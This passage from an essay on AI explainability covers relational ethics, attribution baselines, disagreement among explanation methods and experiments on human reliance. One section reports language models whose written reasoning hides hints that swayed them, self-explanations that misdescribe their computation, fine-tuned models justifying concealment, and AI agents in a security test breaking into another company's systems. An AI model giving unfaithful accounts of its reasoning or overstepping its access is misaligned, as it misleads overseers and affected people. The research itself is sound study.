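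Accountability has met a similar objection. In *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, Kwak and Stefflbauer discuss Birhane's criticism of Western theories of responsibility, including those that build on Bovens. Birhane argues that these theories focus on blaming individuals within Western companies and institutions, and assume that everyone involved has equal moral standing. Relational ethics like Birhane's would start earlier, with how designers plan a system and whether communities control their own data.

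Kwak and Stefflbauer want to combine the two approaches. This seems reasonable, since Bovens's definition allows a community to be the forum. The practical obstacle is the community's limited power. If a Californian company's model rejects an applicant in Ghana, the applicant's community can summon the company to a meeting, but it may have no way to make anyone attend or accept the verdict.

### Answers owed to other people

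Philosophers can also derive a duty to explain from the relationship between those who act and those whom they affect. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, starts with two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle. People are responsible for an action only if they control it and know what they are doing. Aristotle includes the instrument they are using among the things they might not know about. Coeckelbergh applies this to a judge who relies on a model's prediction of reoffending without knowing how the model arrived at it, and who therefore, in a sense, does not know what he or she is doing.

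That reason for explanation concerns only the person who acts. Coeckelbergh adds another that concerns the "responsibility patient", the person affected by the action. Responsibility includes being answerable to someone, so a judge who cannot say why a defendant must stay in prison also fails the defendant. On this view, an airline similarly owes passengers' families an answer after a crash because the crash affected them, even if they do not plan to contest anything or change how they live. The argument therefore does not depend on the lone chooser for whom Vredenburgh's right to explanation seems to be meant.

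Much of Coeckelbergh's account fits communitarian ethics well. He allows others to demand an explanation on behalf of someone who is in no position to ask, so a family or a village could ask for a member. He also wants people, not machines, to give the explanations. They should find out what those affected want to know and decide what to tell them based on that. The technology only has to be transparent enough to make this possible.

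Metz's theory supports a similar conclusion. A lender that turns people down without saying why hardly treats them as part of a "we" and shows little concern for how they will manage.

These arguments give clearer support for a duty to answer than for a duty to explain a model. The airline could tell the families which people approved the software, which warnings managers ignored and what the company will change. It might be able to do this without knowing exactly why the software pushed the nose down. That would be enough for some families, but others would want to know what happened in the last minutes of the flight, and to tell them, the airline would have to understand the software. Coeckelbergh also acknowledges that starting from Aristotle has its limits, so the argument shows only that the duty can stand without individualist premises, not that people in other traditions accept it.

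Confucian ethics, a non-Western example, holds that people become virtuous by fulfilling their roles toward others, such as parent, teacher or friend, and by reflecting on how well they do so. Wen, Han and Williams (2022) applied this to robots that talk with people about right and wrong. Researchers usually give such robots general rules, and Wen and colleagues added a way to reason and communicate in terms of roles. For instance, if a visitor asked a hospital robot to read out a patient's file, the robot might refuse and say that revealing secrets is wrong. It might also say that a good assistant protects the patients in its care.

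A Confucian view may change which reasons an explanation cites, but someone still gives reasons. A loan officer could explain a refusal by saying what a responsible lender owes to a customer who might struggle to repay. One danger is that roles will also determine who may ask for reasons. An institution that expects borrowers or junior employees to defer could treat their questions as bad manners. Confucians can reply that lenders and employers also have duties in their roles, and that someone who evades a fair question is performing the role badly.

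### Individuals within communities

Communitarians disagree about how much say the individual should have, and this affects who should receive an explanation. Menkiti gives duties priority over rights. On such a view, a lender might have a duty to explain its decisions even if the applicant has no right to an explanation. The lender could then fulfil its duty by explaining the decision to the head of the family or the village, and the applicant might never hear the reasons. But if the applicant has a right to an explanation, nobody else can waive it for them.

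Gyekye's moderate communitarianism leaves room for such a right, which weakens the claim that a duty owed to individuals is foreign to African thought. But Gyekye's position has critics. Ansah and Mensah argue that it repeats the radical view it was meant to replace, and Bernard Matolino's *Radicals versus Moderates* (2009) disputes both Gyekye's attack on Menkiti and the claim that the moderate version gives rights more weight. Anyone who says that "African values" do or do not support a right to explanation is therefore taking a side in this debate.

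African traditions also contain warnings against going along with others. Imafidon retells a story that the theologian Bénézet Bujo uses to make this point. A leopard and a cunning little animal named Mbepele do everything together. Mbepele proposes that they each drown their mother, but he hides his own and throws a wooden mortar into the river, wrapped in a cloth stained red to look like blood. The leopard believes him and kills his own mother. When he discovers the trick, he kills Mbepele's mother too, and the friendship ends. Bujo's moral is that individuals must not blindly follow the group.

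Generalising about Africa is risky. Segun warns against treating African ethics as uniform, and limits the discussion to English-language work from western, southern and eastern Africa. *Beyond the Algorithm* uses Ubuntu as a source of philosophical ideas and says explicitly that it is not describing what Africans "really believe". Barrett and colleagues complain that writers from outside Africa rarely look beyond Ubuntu, and mention alternatives such as the Yoruba concept of *iwa* (character) and the Ethiopian philosophy of *Medemer* (coming together). *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* adds that this narrow focus overlooks African thinkers who developed their ideas through travel and encounters with other peoples.

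The contrast with the West is just as easy to exaggerate. Coeckelbergh's argument is relational and begins with Aristotle, and Kwak and Stefflbauer discuss a tradition of feminist ethics in Europe and North America that centres on care and relationships.

Communal values can also hurt members of the community. Kwak and Stefflbauer report the criticism that people in some African societies have used Ubuntu to justify patriarchal and nationalist practices, though they think the colonial background helps explain this. Imafidon argues that an ethics of relationships can harm as well as help "othered" patients, whom a culture's idea of a person may exclude. Anyone whom the community regards as less than a full person has particular reason to want an explanation that does not come through its leaders.

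### Culture as an excuse

At the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna in 1993, countries including Singapore, Malaysia, China and Iran asked for human rights practice to accommodate cultural and economic differences. Nickel (2020) writes in *Human Rights* that Western representatives tended to see this as an excuse for repression. Advocates of "Asian values" wanted to give less weight to some human rights, without abolishing them all, and wanted Western governments to stop criticising them over those rights. The rights in question, particularly fundamental freedoms and rights of democratic participation, are also the ones citizens most need to criticise their own governments.

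Pak-Hang Wong's *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) raises the same problem for AI. Wong warns that "malignant actors" can appeal to local culture by saying that it lacks a certain value, such as privacy, or that it upholds a conflicting one, such as state intervention. A lender that wanted to avoid explaining its decisions could say that its customers have never expected explanations, or that they prefer to trust those in authority.

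Wong still considers culture relevant. Many people hope that human rights can provide a universal framework for governing AI, and Wong criticises them for neglecting cultural differences. Wong argues that without an account of culture, the framework is philosophically incomplete and may be hard to apply outside the West.

Universalists are less accommodating. Cao, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, argues that exceptions for culture gradually destroy the principle of human rights and do particular harm to women, because people often invoke tradition to defend practices that deny women freedom. Some scholars think the West should learn from Confucian and Ubuntu values. *A preliminary consequential evaluation of the roles of cultures in human rights* argues that this would not follow even if they had described both cultures correctly, and proposes judging human rights by their consequences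 instead. By the same reasoning, the popularity of explicability in Europe is not a reason to adopt it there.

Coeckelbergh (2025) agrees with Wong that cultural differences matter and that nobody should use them as an excuse. He discusses ethical pluralism, a middle position that Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro developed for information technology. Pluralists look for common ground through dialogue between cultures, while letting each culture put shared values into practice differently. For explanation, the shared value might be that people harmed by a decision can get an answer from someone who has to respond. Societies could then differ over whether the answer goes to a person, a household or an assembly. Coeckelbergh doubts that such dialogue will get far while governments compete with one another over AI.

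When someone declares that a community does not need explanations, the lender saves the cost of producing them and avoids awkward questions about its formula. A government that uses an opaque system to detect welfare fraud faces fewer challenges, and community leaders may gain influence if officials deal only with them. The person who loses a loan or a benefit gains very little. The lender's word should therefore not be enough to establish the claim about the community, though the claim may still be true.

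One check is whether the lender offers anything in place of individual explanations. A lender that sincerely believed its customers made decisions as families would explain its refusals to families, and one that believed in the authority of village assemblies would answer to them. If it cites communal values but explains itself to nobody, it is applying only the parts of those values that suit it. Another check is whether community members can disagree safely. Even if a large majority were content to trust the lender, they could not waive an explanation on behalf of the woman whose application the lender had refused.

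## Whether explanations describe what the system did

A forum cannot fairly judge a lender by its stated reasons if something else produced the refusal. Anyone who has the loan formula can easily check the reasons by redoing the arithmetic. But even then, two accurate explanations of the same refusal can look completely different.

### One refusal, two baselines

A feature attribution takes the gap between an applicant's score and a baseline score and divides it among the inputs. The lender could use either of these baselines:

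| | Income | Debt | Years at address | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 40 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| Average applicant | 45 | 5 | 4 | 55 |
| Average approved applicant | 60 | 5 | 2 | 60 |

The refused applicant scored 15 points less than the average applicant. Lower income accounts for 5 of those points, and the other 10 come from two fewer years at the address, at five points a year. The refused applicant scored 20 points less than the average approved applicant, and all of that difference comes from income, because their debt and years at the address are the same.

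Both attributions are correct. The lender picks the baseline, so it can truthfully name the address as the main reason or leave it out. Neither attribution mentions debt, because the applicant owes no more than other people and so debt does not explain the gap in their scores. However, the applicant would have got the loan if they had no debt.

Lenders have to choose a baseline when they explain why they refused an applicant. US law requires them to give the "principal reasons", a term that *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes as poorly defined. The official commentary on the rules gives two examples of a baseline, all applicants or those who scored at or just above the pass mark, and these can produce different reasons for the same person. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) reports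 that lenders commonly compare a refused applicant with someone who has near-maximum values on every input. It suggests that a median might be more reasonable, but its method works with any reference point and so doesn't determine which baseline a lender should use.

### How post-hoc methods work

A neural network has no list of points for each input, so post-hoc methods mostly work by running it on altered inputs and measuring how the output changes. One widely used family of methods, including SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory. The software starts from the baseline and swaps in the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

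When inputs interact, the order in which the software swaps them in affects the explanation. Suppose a model gives a bonus of 20 points to anyone who has both an income of at least 45 and at least four years at the same address. The average applicant meets both conditions and the refused applicant meets neither. If the software swaps in the refused applicant's income first, the bonus disappears at that step and the software attributes all 20 points to income. If it swaps in the years first, it attributes all 20 points to the years. The Shapley value averages over the two orders and assigns 10 points to each input. This is a sensible convention, but the model itself does not divide the bonus between them.

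The number of model runs needed also grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts a lender's inputs into six groups, which takes 64 runs for each baseline. Twenty separate inputs would take more than a million, so software often estimates the answer from a sample of runs. Grouping reduces the number of runs but makes the result less specific. If the group for credit cards and similar borrowing counts against someone, that alone does not show whether the problem was a high balance or a low credit limit.

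LIME, another popular method, creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula depends partly on how different the copies are from the original. Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if each input changed by a tiny amount. In the bonus example, a tiny rise in the refused applicant's income would not trigger the bonus, so a gradient method would attribute none of the missing bonus to income, while the Shapley value would attribute 10 of the 20 points to it. Both methods describe the model accurately, but they measure different things, and an applicant whose refusal letter says only that income "contributed most" cannot tell which one the lender measured.

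### How often the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six post-hoc explanation methods on four datasets covering defendants, loan applicants, news articles and images. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger on the loan data, which had 20 inputs, and stronger still on the news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the most important words in the same positions. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely.

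Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had run into conflicting explanations at work. One had seen a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. In a separate exercise, the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

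*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that it usually makes little sense to ask which method is correct. Every method depends on choices such as the baseline and what counts as the absence of an input, and no method can have all the properties that people reasonably want. The paper proposes a checklist for reporting these choices alongside the result. A lender could also report its choices, and a phrase such as "compared with the average approved applicant" would fit easily in a letter. The applicant would then know what the explanation means, though the lender would still have chosen the comparison.

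*GRANITE* (2026) offers a way to find regions of the data in which explanations from different methods agree, which could help a lender identify the applicants for whom the choice of method matters. But *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which concerns software that detects floods in radar images, warns that methods can agree and all be wrong.

Explanations depend on the choice of model as well as the choice of explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used 24 datasets to compare models that made the same predictions. In 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons, SHAP ranked the inputs substantially differently for the two models. Most of the disagreements were between models of different types, such as decision trees and linear formulas. In one example, two models rated a defendant high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions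 for one and age for the other.

Each explanation may still be faithful to its own model, because the two models may have reached the same prediction in different ways. But if a court had bought the other model, the defendant would have received the same rating but a different reason for it. The result therefore undermines the idea that an accurate explanation reveals something about the defendant that any good model would have found.

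### Tests that disagree too

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A forum may therefore be unable to settle conflicts between explanations by testing which is most faithful.

Suppose an insurer's model flags any claim that comes from a new customer or arrives at night, and a new customer files a claim at midnight. The explanation cites only that the customer is new. One standard test, sufficiency, keeps the cited input and removes the rest. The model still flags the claim, so the explanation passes. Another standard test, comprehensiveness, removes only the cited input. The model still flags the claim because it arrived at night, so the explanation fails.

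Shanklin and colleagues think the general requirement of faithfulness leaves some choices open, but they do not conclude that the goal is meaningless, and they think the purpose of an explanation can settle some of these choices. Sufficiency is the right test if the new customer wants to know whether being new was enough to trigger the flag, and comprehensiveness is right for finding out whether a longstanding customer would have avoided it. When they applied this approach to a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing which reasons to give refused applicants, the setting justified some of the bank's choices but left others unresolved.

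### When the explainer has something to lose

These choices do little harm when everyone wants the same thing. An engineer trying to fix a model, for example, can run several methods and treat each result as a clue. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the situation is very different when a bank has to explain a refusal to a customer who may sue. The bank benefits from an explanation that nobody can contest, and it controls the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data and the model.

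Bordt and colleagues claim that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for its output, so a customer cannot accuse a bank of hiding it. They found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a standard dataset of German loan applicants. In another experiment, they compared the explanations of an accurate breast cancer classifier with those of the same classifier trained on random diagnoses. The two sets were hard to tell apart, so an explanation can look plausible even when the model has learned nothing useful. Other researchers have shown that a provider can manipulate explanations so that they look acceptable.

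An outside examiner would need to be able to run the model to check whether an explanation fits it. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access can test the model for discrimination directly, which makes the explanation redundant. They recommend ignoring the bank's explanations.

This goes a little far, because an explanation gives the examiner a specific claim to test, and a false one is itself evidence of misconduct. If a bank writes that an applicant would have got the loan with no debt, and the examiner finds that the model still refuses, the bank has to account for the false statement. A regulator could also reduce the bank's freedom by prescribing one method and one baseline for every lender. Banks could then no longer pick whichever suited them for each customer, though prescribing a baseline would not make it the true one. They could still choose among models, and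 Thackshanaramana's results suggest that this would leave them considerable freedom.

The argument is strongest for the applicant who has only the letter. The applicant cannot run the model, does not know which explanations the bank rejected, and relies on an opponent's account.

### Rudin's alternative

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models used for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. If an explanation matched the opaque model in every case, it could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and the person reading it cannot tell whether their own case is one of them.

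Attributions for an interpretable model still depend on the choice of baseline, and the two conflicting attributions at the start of this section both came from a one-line formula. But an applicant who has the formula does not need to trust the lender's summary of it. The applicant can try the other baseline, or skip attributions and work out what would have raised the score. Bordt and colleagues expect most of their criticisms not to apply to interpretable models, though in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested such models between parties with opposing interests.

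The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate, and Krishna and colleagues write that complex models such as neural networks often do better. Rudin argues that the difference is often negligible when the data are tables of meaningful variables, such as income and debt. Bordt and colleagues provide some incidental support. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model performed about as well as a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the two agreed on 94 percent of their predictions. On a breast cancer dataset, both kinds of model made few errors. These are small, tidy datasets that researchers use for practice, so they show that a simple model can lose almost no accuracy, but not that this would hold for a large bank. A bank could find out by building both kinds of model and comparing them on its own past loans.

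Rudin's advice is harder to follow for images and text. Nobody has a short formula for reading a mammogram, and Leonelli objects that a decision tree cannot replace a language model. That is true of tasks such as reading a claimant's letters, but lending decisions rarely require a language model. Rudin's advice therefore still applies to much of the scoring and ranking that has worried defenders of explicability, though it helps little with chatbots.

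### Models that explain themselves

A language model can produce a fluent explanation of its own answer with very little extra computation. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning is more text from the same system, and it may or may not be an accurate record of the computation that produced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had changed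 it.

Another Anthropic paper from the same year, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanation with its internal activity. When researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, it used two pathways at once. One estimated the total and the other computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. The model had learned to add from one kind of example and to explain addition from another, and nothing in its training required the two to match.

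The mismatch in the addition case is harmless because the answer was right and anyone can check it. A similar mismatch could harm a loan applicant. If a language model wrote that it had refused someone because of debt, when the deciding factor was their address, the applicant might pay off the debt and be refused again.

Nguyen and colleagues later found a related problem when they put three fairly small language models through 100 moral dilemmas, such as whether to reveal a user's secret to the user's partner. The reasons the models gave diverged systematically from the actions they chose. Models that the researchers had fine-tuned on norm-breaking examples sometimes justified concealment in language associated with safety, such as "setting boundaries".

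Nguyen and colleagues still think auditors can use such rationales, since a forum cannot observe anyone's internal processes and even an invented rationale reveals something about a model's priorities. Their argument is more convincing for patterns across thousands of answers than for a single decision. Forums compare the accounts they hear with documents and other witnesses, and an official whose account turned out to be false would be in more trouble for giving it.

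Written reasoning can be much more informative when a task is too hard for a model to complete without it, because the model has to leave some trace of its intermediate steps, as a person doing long division does. But this advantage is shrinking, and as models improve, their written reasoning may become a less complete record of how they reached an answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

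### Reading the model's internals

Researchers can examine a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its units as it processes an input, instead of relying on the model's own account of what it did. One technique, the Jacobian lens, translates activations from partway through a model into words.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a more reliable version of a tool for finding the intermediate ideas a model uses. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for instance, such a tool might detect "Texas" before the model answers "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the result like preliminary findings shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

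According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Incident investigators can use them to test a specific suspicion, such as whether a model recognised that an action was forbidden before taking it. But the text these tools produce is itself an explanation, so someone has to establish whether it is faithful, and a court would need to know how often the tool is wrong.

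A 2025 study listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* found some evidence that language models can report on their own internal states. If this ability became reliable, self-explanations would be stronger evidence. For now, researchers can tell an accurate self-report from a plausible invention only by comparing the report with the model's internals or behaviour.

### Who could check an explanation

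Outsiders often have much less access than these methods require. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that investigators from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had written but could not test it by rerunning that model under changed conditions.

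How much of an explanation a forum can verify depends on what it has in front of it.

| What the forum has | What it can check | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal letter | Whether the facts about the applicant are right | The applicant |
| Many letters and decisions | Whether similar people received different results or reasons | Applicants who pool their letters |
| An interpretable formula | Every counterfactual, and every attribution once the baseline is known | An applicant or adviser |
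| Permission to run the model | Whether a counterfactual is true, and whether something the explanation left out changes the result | An auditor, regulator or court expert |
| The model's weights, code and training data | Whether the lender applied its method properly, what other methods show, and what the internals suggest | A regulator or court with specialist help |

An examiner can often test an explanation by running the model, without access to its weights. Suppose a language model screens job applications and attributes one rejection to a lack of experience. The examiner can change only the name on the application and run the model again, repeating the test many times with each name because language models can give different answers to identical inputs. If the rejection rate changes with the name, the explanation left out something important.

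Such a test requires the employer to keep the application, the instructions it gave the model and the exact version of the model it used. An employer that rents a language model from another company may control only the first two. The developer can withdraw the old version at any time, and usually only the developer can give access to the model's internals. A labour tribunal trying to verify the employer's explanation might therefore need the cooperation of a company that took no part in the hiring decision.

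## Whether people use explanations to find errors

An accurate explanation helps only if someone can use it, for example to overrule or challenge a wrong output. Experiments can test whether people use explanations this way.

The experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. The first is whether people feel informed, such as whether a refused applicant says the lender's letter made the decision clear. The second is whether a loan officer follows the score when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. The third is whether an applicant refused by mistake gets the refusal reversed. People can feel informed without achieving either of the other two outcomes. An applicant who finds "your income was too low" clear may never appeal, even if a clerk typed in the wrong income.

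### Seeing the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), an influential early study, reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two or eight features of each apartment. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions.

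The harder test was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the odd layout. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than people who could not, even though the formula showed the amount added for each bathroom.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload kept people who were reading the formula from noticing that an apartment was unusual. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments nearly eliminated the harm from showing the formula, but people who saw the formula still had no advantage over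 those who didn't.

A formula may be a poor explanation for people who don't work with formulas. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations in words with 1,626 users. Some tasks asked participants to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, with the words that most influenced the AI highlighted. Another used questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT), with a short written argument for the AI's answer. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that participants couldn't do best by copying it.

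On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84 percent of the time and unaided people 82 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw the highlighted words reached 88 percent. The explanations didn't improve accuracy because they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The book reviews were a partial exception. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer was associated with better results on those reviews when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes unaided.

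### Pooling the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result, and the researchers suggested that the field might pay less attention to explanations.

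In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same studies and blamed their design. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, people who received explanations did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of human and AI alone. With feedback, they did 0.3 standard deviations better, although the margin of error included zero. People probably need to see how often persuasive explanations turn out to be wrong before they can use them well.

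But none of the studies varied the feedback, so something else about them may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues also gave participants feedback after each review. Participants who had the AI's help outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but they did about as well without explanations as with them. Explanations may need feedback to help in some tasks, but feedback was not enough to make them help in this one.

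The newest pooled result is more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This time, the gain over people alone was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation. The researchers treat this as a lead to test in further experiments, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many other ways.

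Even if explanations caused the larger gain, people may not have used them to find errors. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and an unaided person is right in 60. An explanation that persuades this person to accept every answer raises their score from 60 to 80, but they catch none of the AI's 20 mistakes. To distinguish persuasion from error detection, researchers have to report separately what people do when the AI is wrong.

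### What people do when the AI is wrong

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, with a chance to change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent, after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation.

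In the second experiment, 100 people solved similar puzzles with different kinds of help or none. Every kind of AI help improved accuracy, but adding explanations or probabilities to the AI's answer did not improve accuracy significantly more than the answer alone.

The third experiment used LSAT questions and gave a very different result. Each of 80 participants answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right on six of them. They saw either the AI's answer alone or the answer with one of three additions.

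| What participants saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Seeing the AI's own explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points over seeing the answer alone. Since six in ten of the AI's answers were right, about 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers (0.6 × 26.7) and 8 from correcting more wrong ones (0.4 × 20). People therefore detected more errors, which counts against the view that explanations only persuade. But each group had just 20 people, and even the best group missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

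The type of task probably explains much of the contrast. An LSAT question consists of a short argument, so a reader can compare each step of the AI's reasoning with the text and find the one that doesn't follow. A verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check. The quality of the explanations also matters, since the AI's explanations worked better than the experts' explanations, which came from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues.

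*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested a kind of model designed to be easy to check. The model first predicts which of a few named features are present, such as a striped chest on a bird, and bases its answer only on those. A user who sees that the model missed the stripes can switch that feature on, and the answer updates. In two studies, 705 people sorted emails into honest and fraudulent ones or told apart two species of sparrow. They had either no help, the model's answer alone, the answer with its features, or the answer with features they could change. The model was right 80 percent of the time.

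For emails, people's overall accuracy was 76 percent without help, 81 percent with the model's answer alone and 83 percent with features of either kind, which was not significantly better than the answer alone. But when the model was wrong, 68 percent of people who saw fixed features judged the email correctly, compared with 55 percent of those who saw only the answer.

Participants' accuracy on sparrows was 73 percent without help, 79 percent with the model's answer alone, 82 percent when they also saw its features, and 83 percent when they could change those features. Only the two groups that saw features did significantly better than the group without help. Participants changed 33 percent of the features the model had got wrong and 5 percent of those it had got right.

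About a third of the people who could change the features never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86 percent, significantly better than with the answer alone. Those who used the tool may just have been more diligent, but Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding people who never changed the features made no such difference for emails.

These experiments mostly vary whether the AI's answer is right, but an explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Imperfections of XAI* with 136 people who identified birds. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's advice with an explanation in words or example pictures. Incorrect explanations affected how much people relied on the AI and how well people and the AI performed together. People's cognitive style, such as whether they take in words or pictures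 more easily, also affected their decisions with each format. Adding explanations to a good system therefore adds another possible source of mistakes.

### Explanations people like

Some surveys measure what people think of explanations rather than whether they use them to find errors. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, gave 698 people in the United States one of six scenarios, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. Participants ranked six explanations of the outcome on criteria such as how understandable, useful and trustworthy they seemed. A complete list of causes ranked highest overall. For the refused loan, people preferred a counterfactual or a comparison with someone who had got the loan.

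So no single format suits everyone, and a lender that wants satisfied customers should ask them what they prefer. But some of the reasons participants gave are worrying for accountability. About a fifth of participants favoured explanations that mentioned factors they already thought important or left out ones they thought unnecessary. In the loan scenario, one wrote that "income matters". If a lender had refused someone because of their address, that person might prefer a false explanation that cited income to the true one.

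### Getting a decision changed

None of the experiments described above measured whether anyone got a mistaken decision reversed. The two meta-analyses cover nearly 500 papers, but they could hardly fill this gap because they include only experiments in which a person and an AI perform a task together. An applicant who appeals against a loan refusal is not working with the lender's model. The evidence is therefore thinnest on whether explanations help decision subjects get mistakes reversed, which is the outcome that matters most for accountability to them.

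Success in the other experiments may not carry over. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates recourse, in which people change their circumstances to get a better result, from contestation, in which they dispute the decision. Someone might object, for example, that a lender refused them for living in a neighbourhood where many people default. The paper argues that counterfactuals and LIME are of limited value for contestation. In the loan example, an applicant who is told "with no debt you would have been approved" learns how to satisfy the rule but gets no reason to think the rule is unfair.

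*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far counterfactuals help people contest decisions, and reports the criticism that people are unlikely to understand a system's logic well enough to use what they learn. This criticism is stronger when people want to challenge a rule than when they want to correct a fact. For example, an applicant who owes nothing can see that a debt of 5 is a mistake without understanding the model.

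A study of whether explanations help people contest decisions would have to count justified reversals, because neither the number of appeals nor people's satisfaction shows how many errors were corrected. In an invented example, a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them because of typing errors. If the letter gives no reasons, 100 people appeal, including 5 of the 50. If the letter lists the data the lender used, only 60 appeal, including 30 of the 50. Assuming the lender corrects every error that someone reports, the second letter leads to six times as many corrections, despite fewer appeals.

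*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* is somewhat closer to the concerns of the people whom decisions affect. In this 2026 experiment, 48 people made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus simulated information about bias. The bias information made decisions fairer. This would help prisoners, but it depends on the decision-maker acting well and gives prisoners no way to challenge one who doesn't.

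### When an explanation is usable

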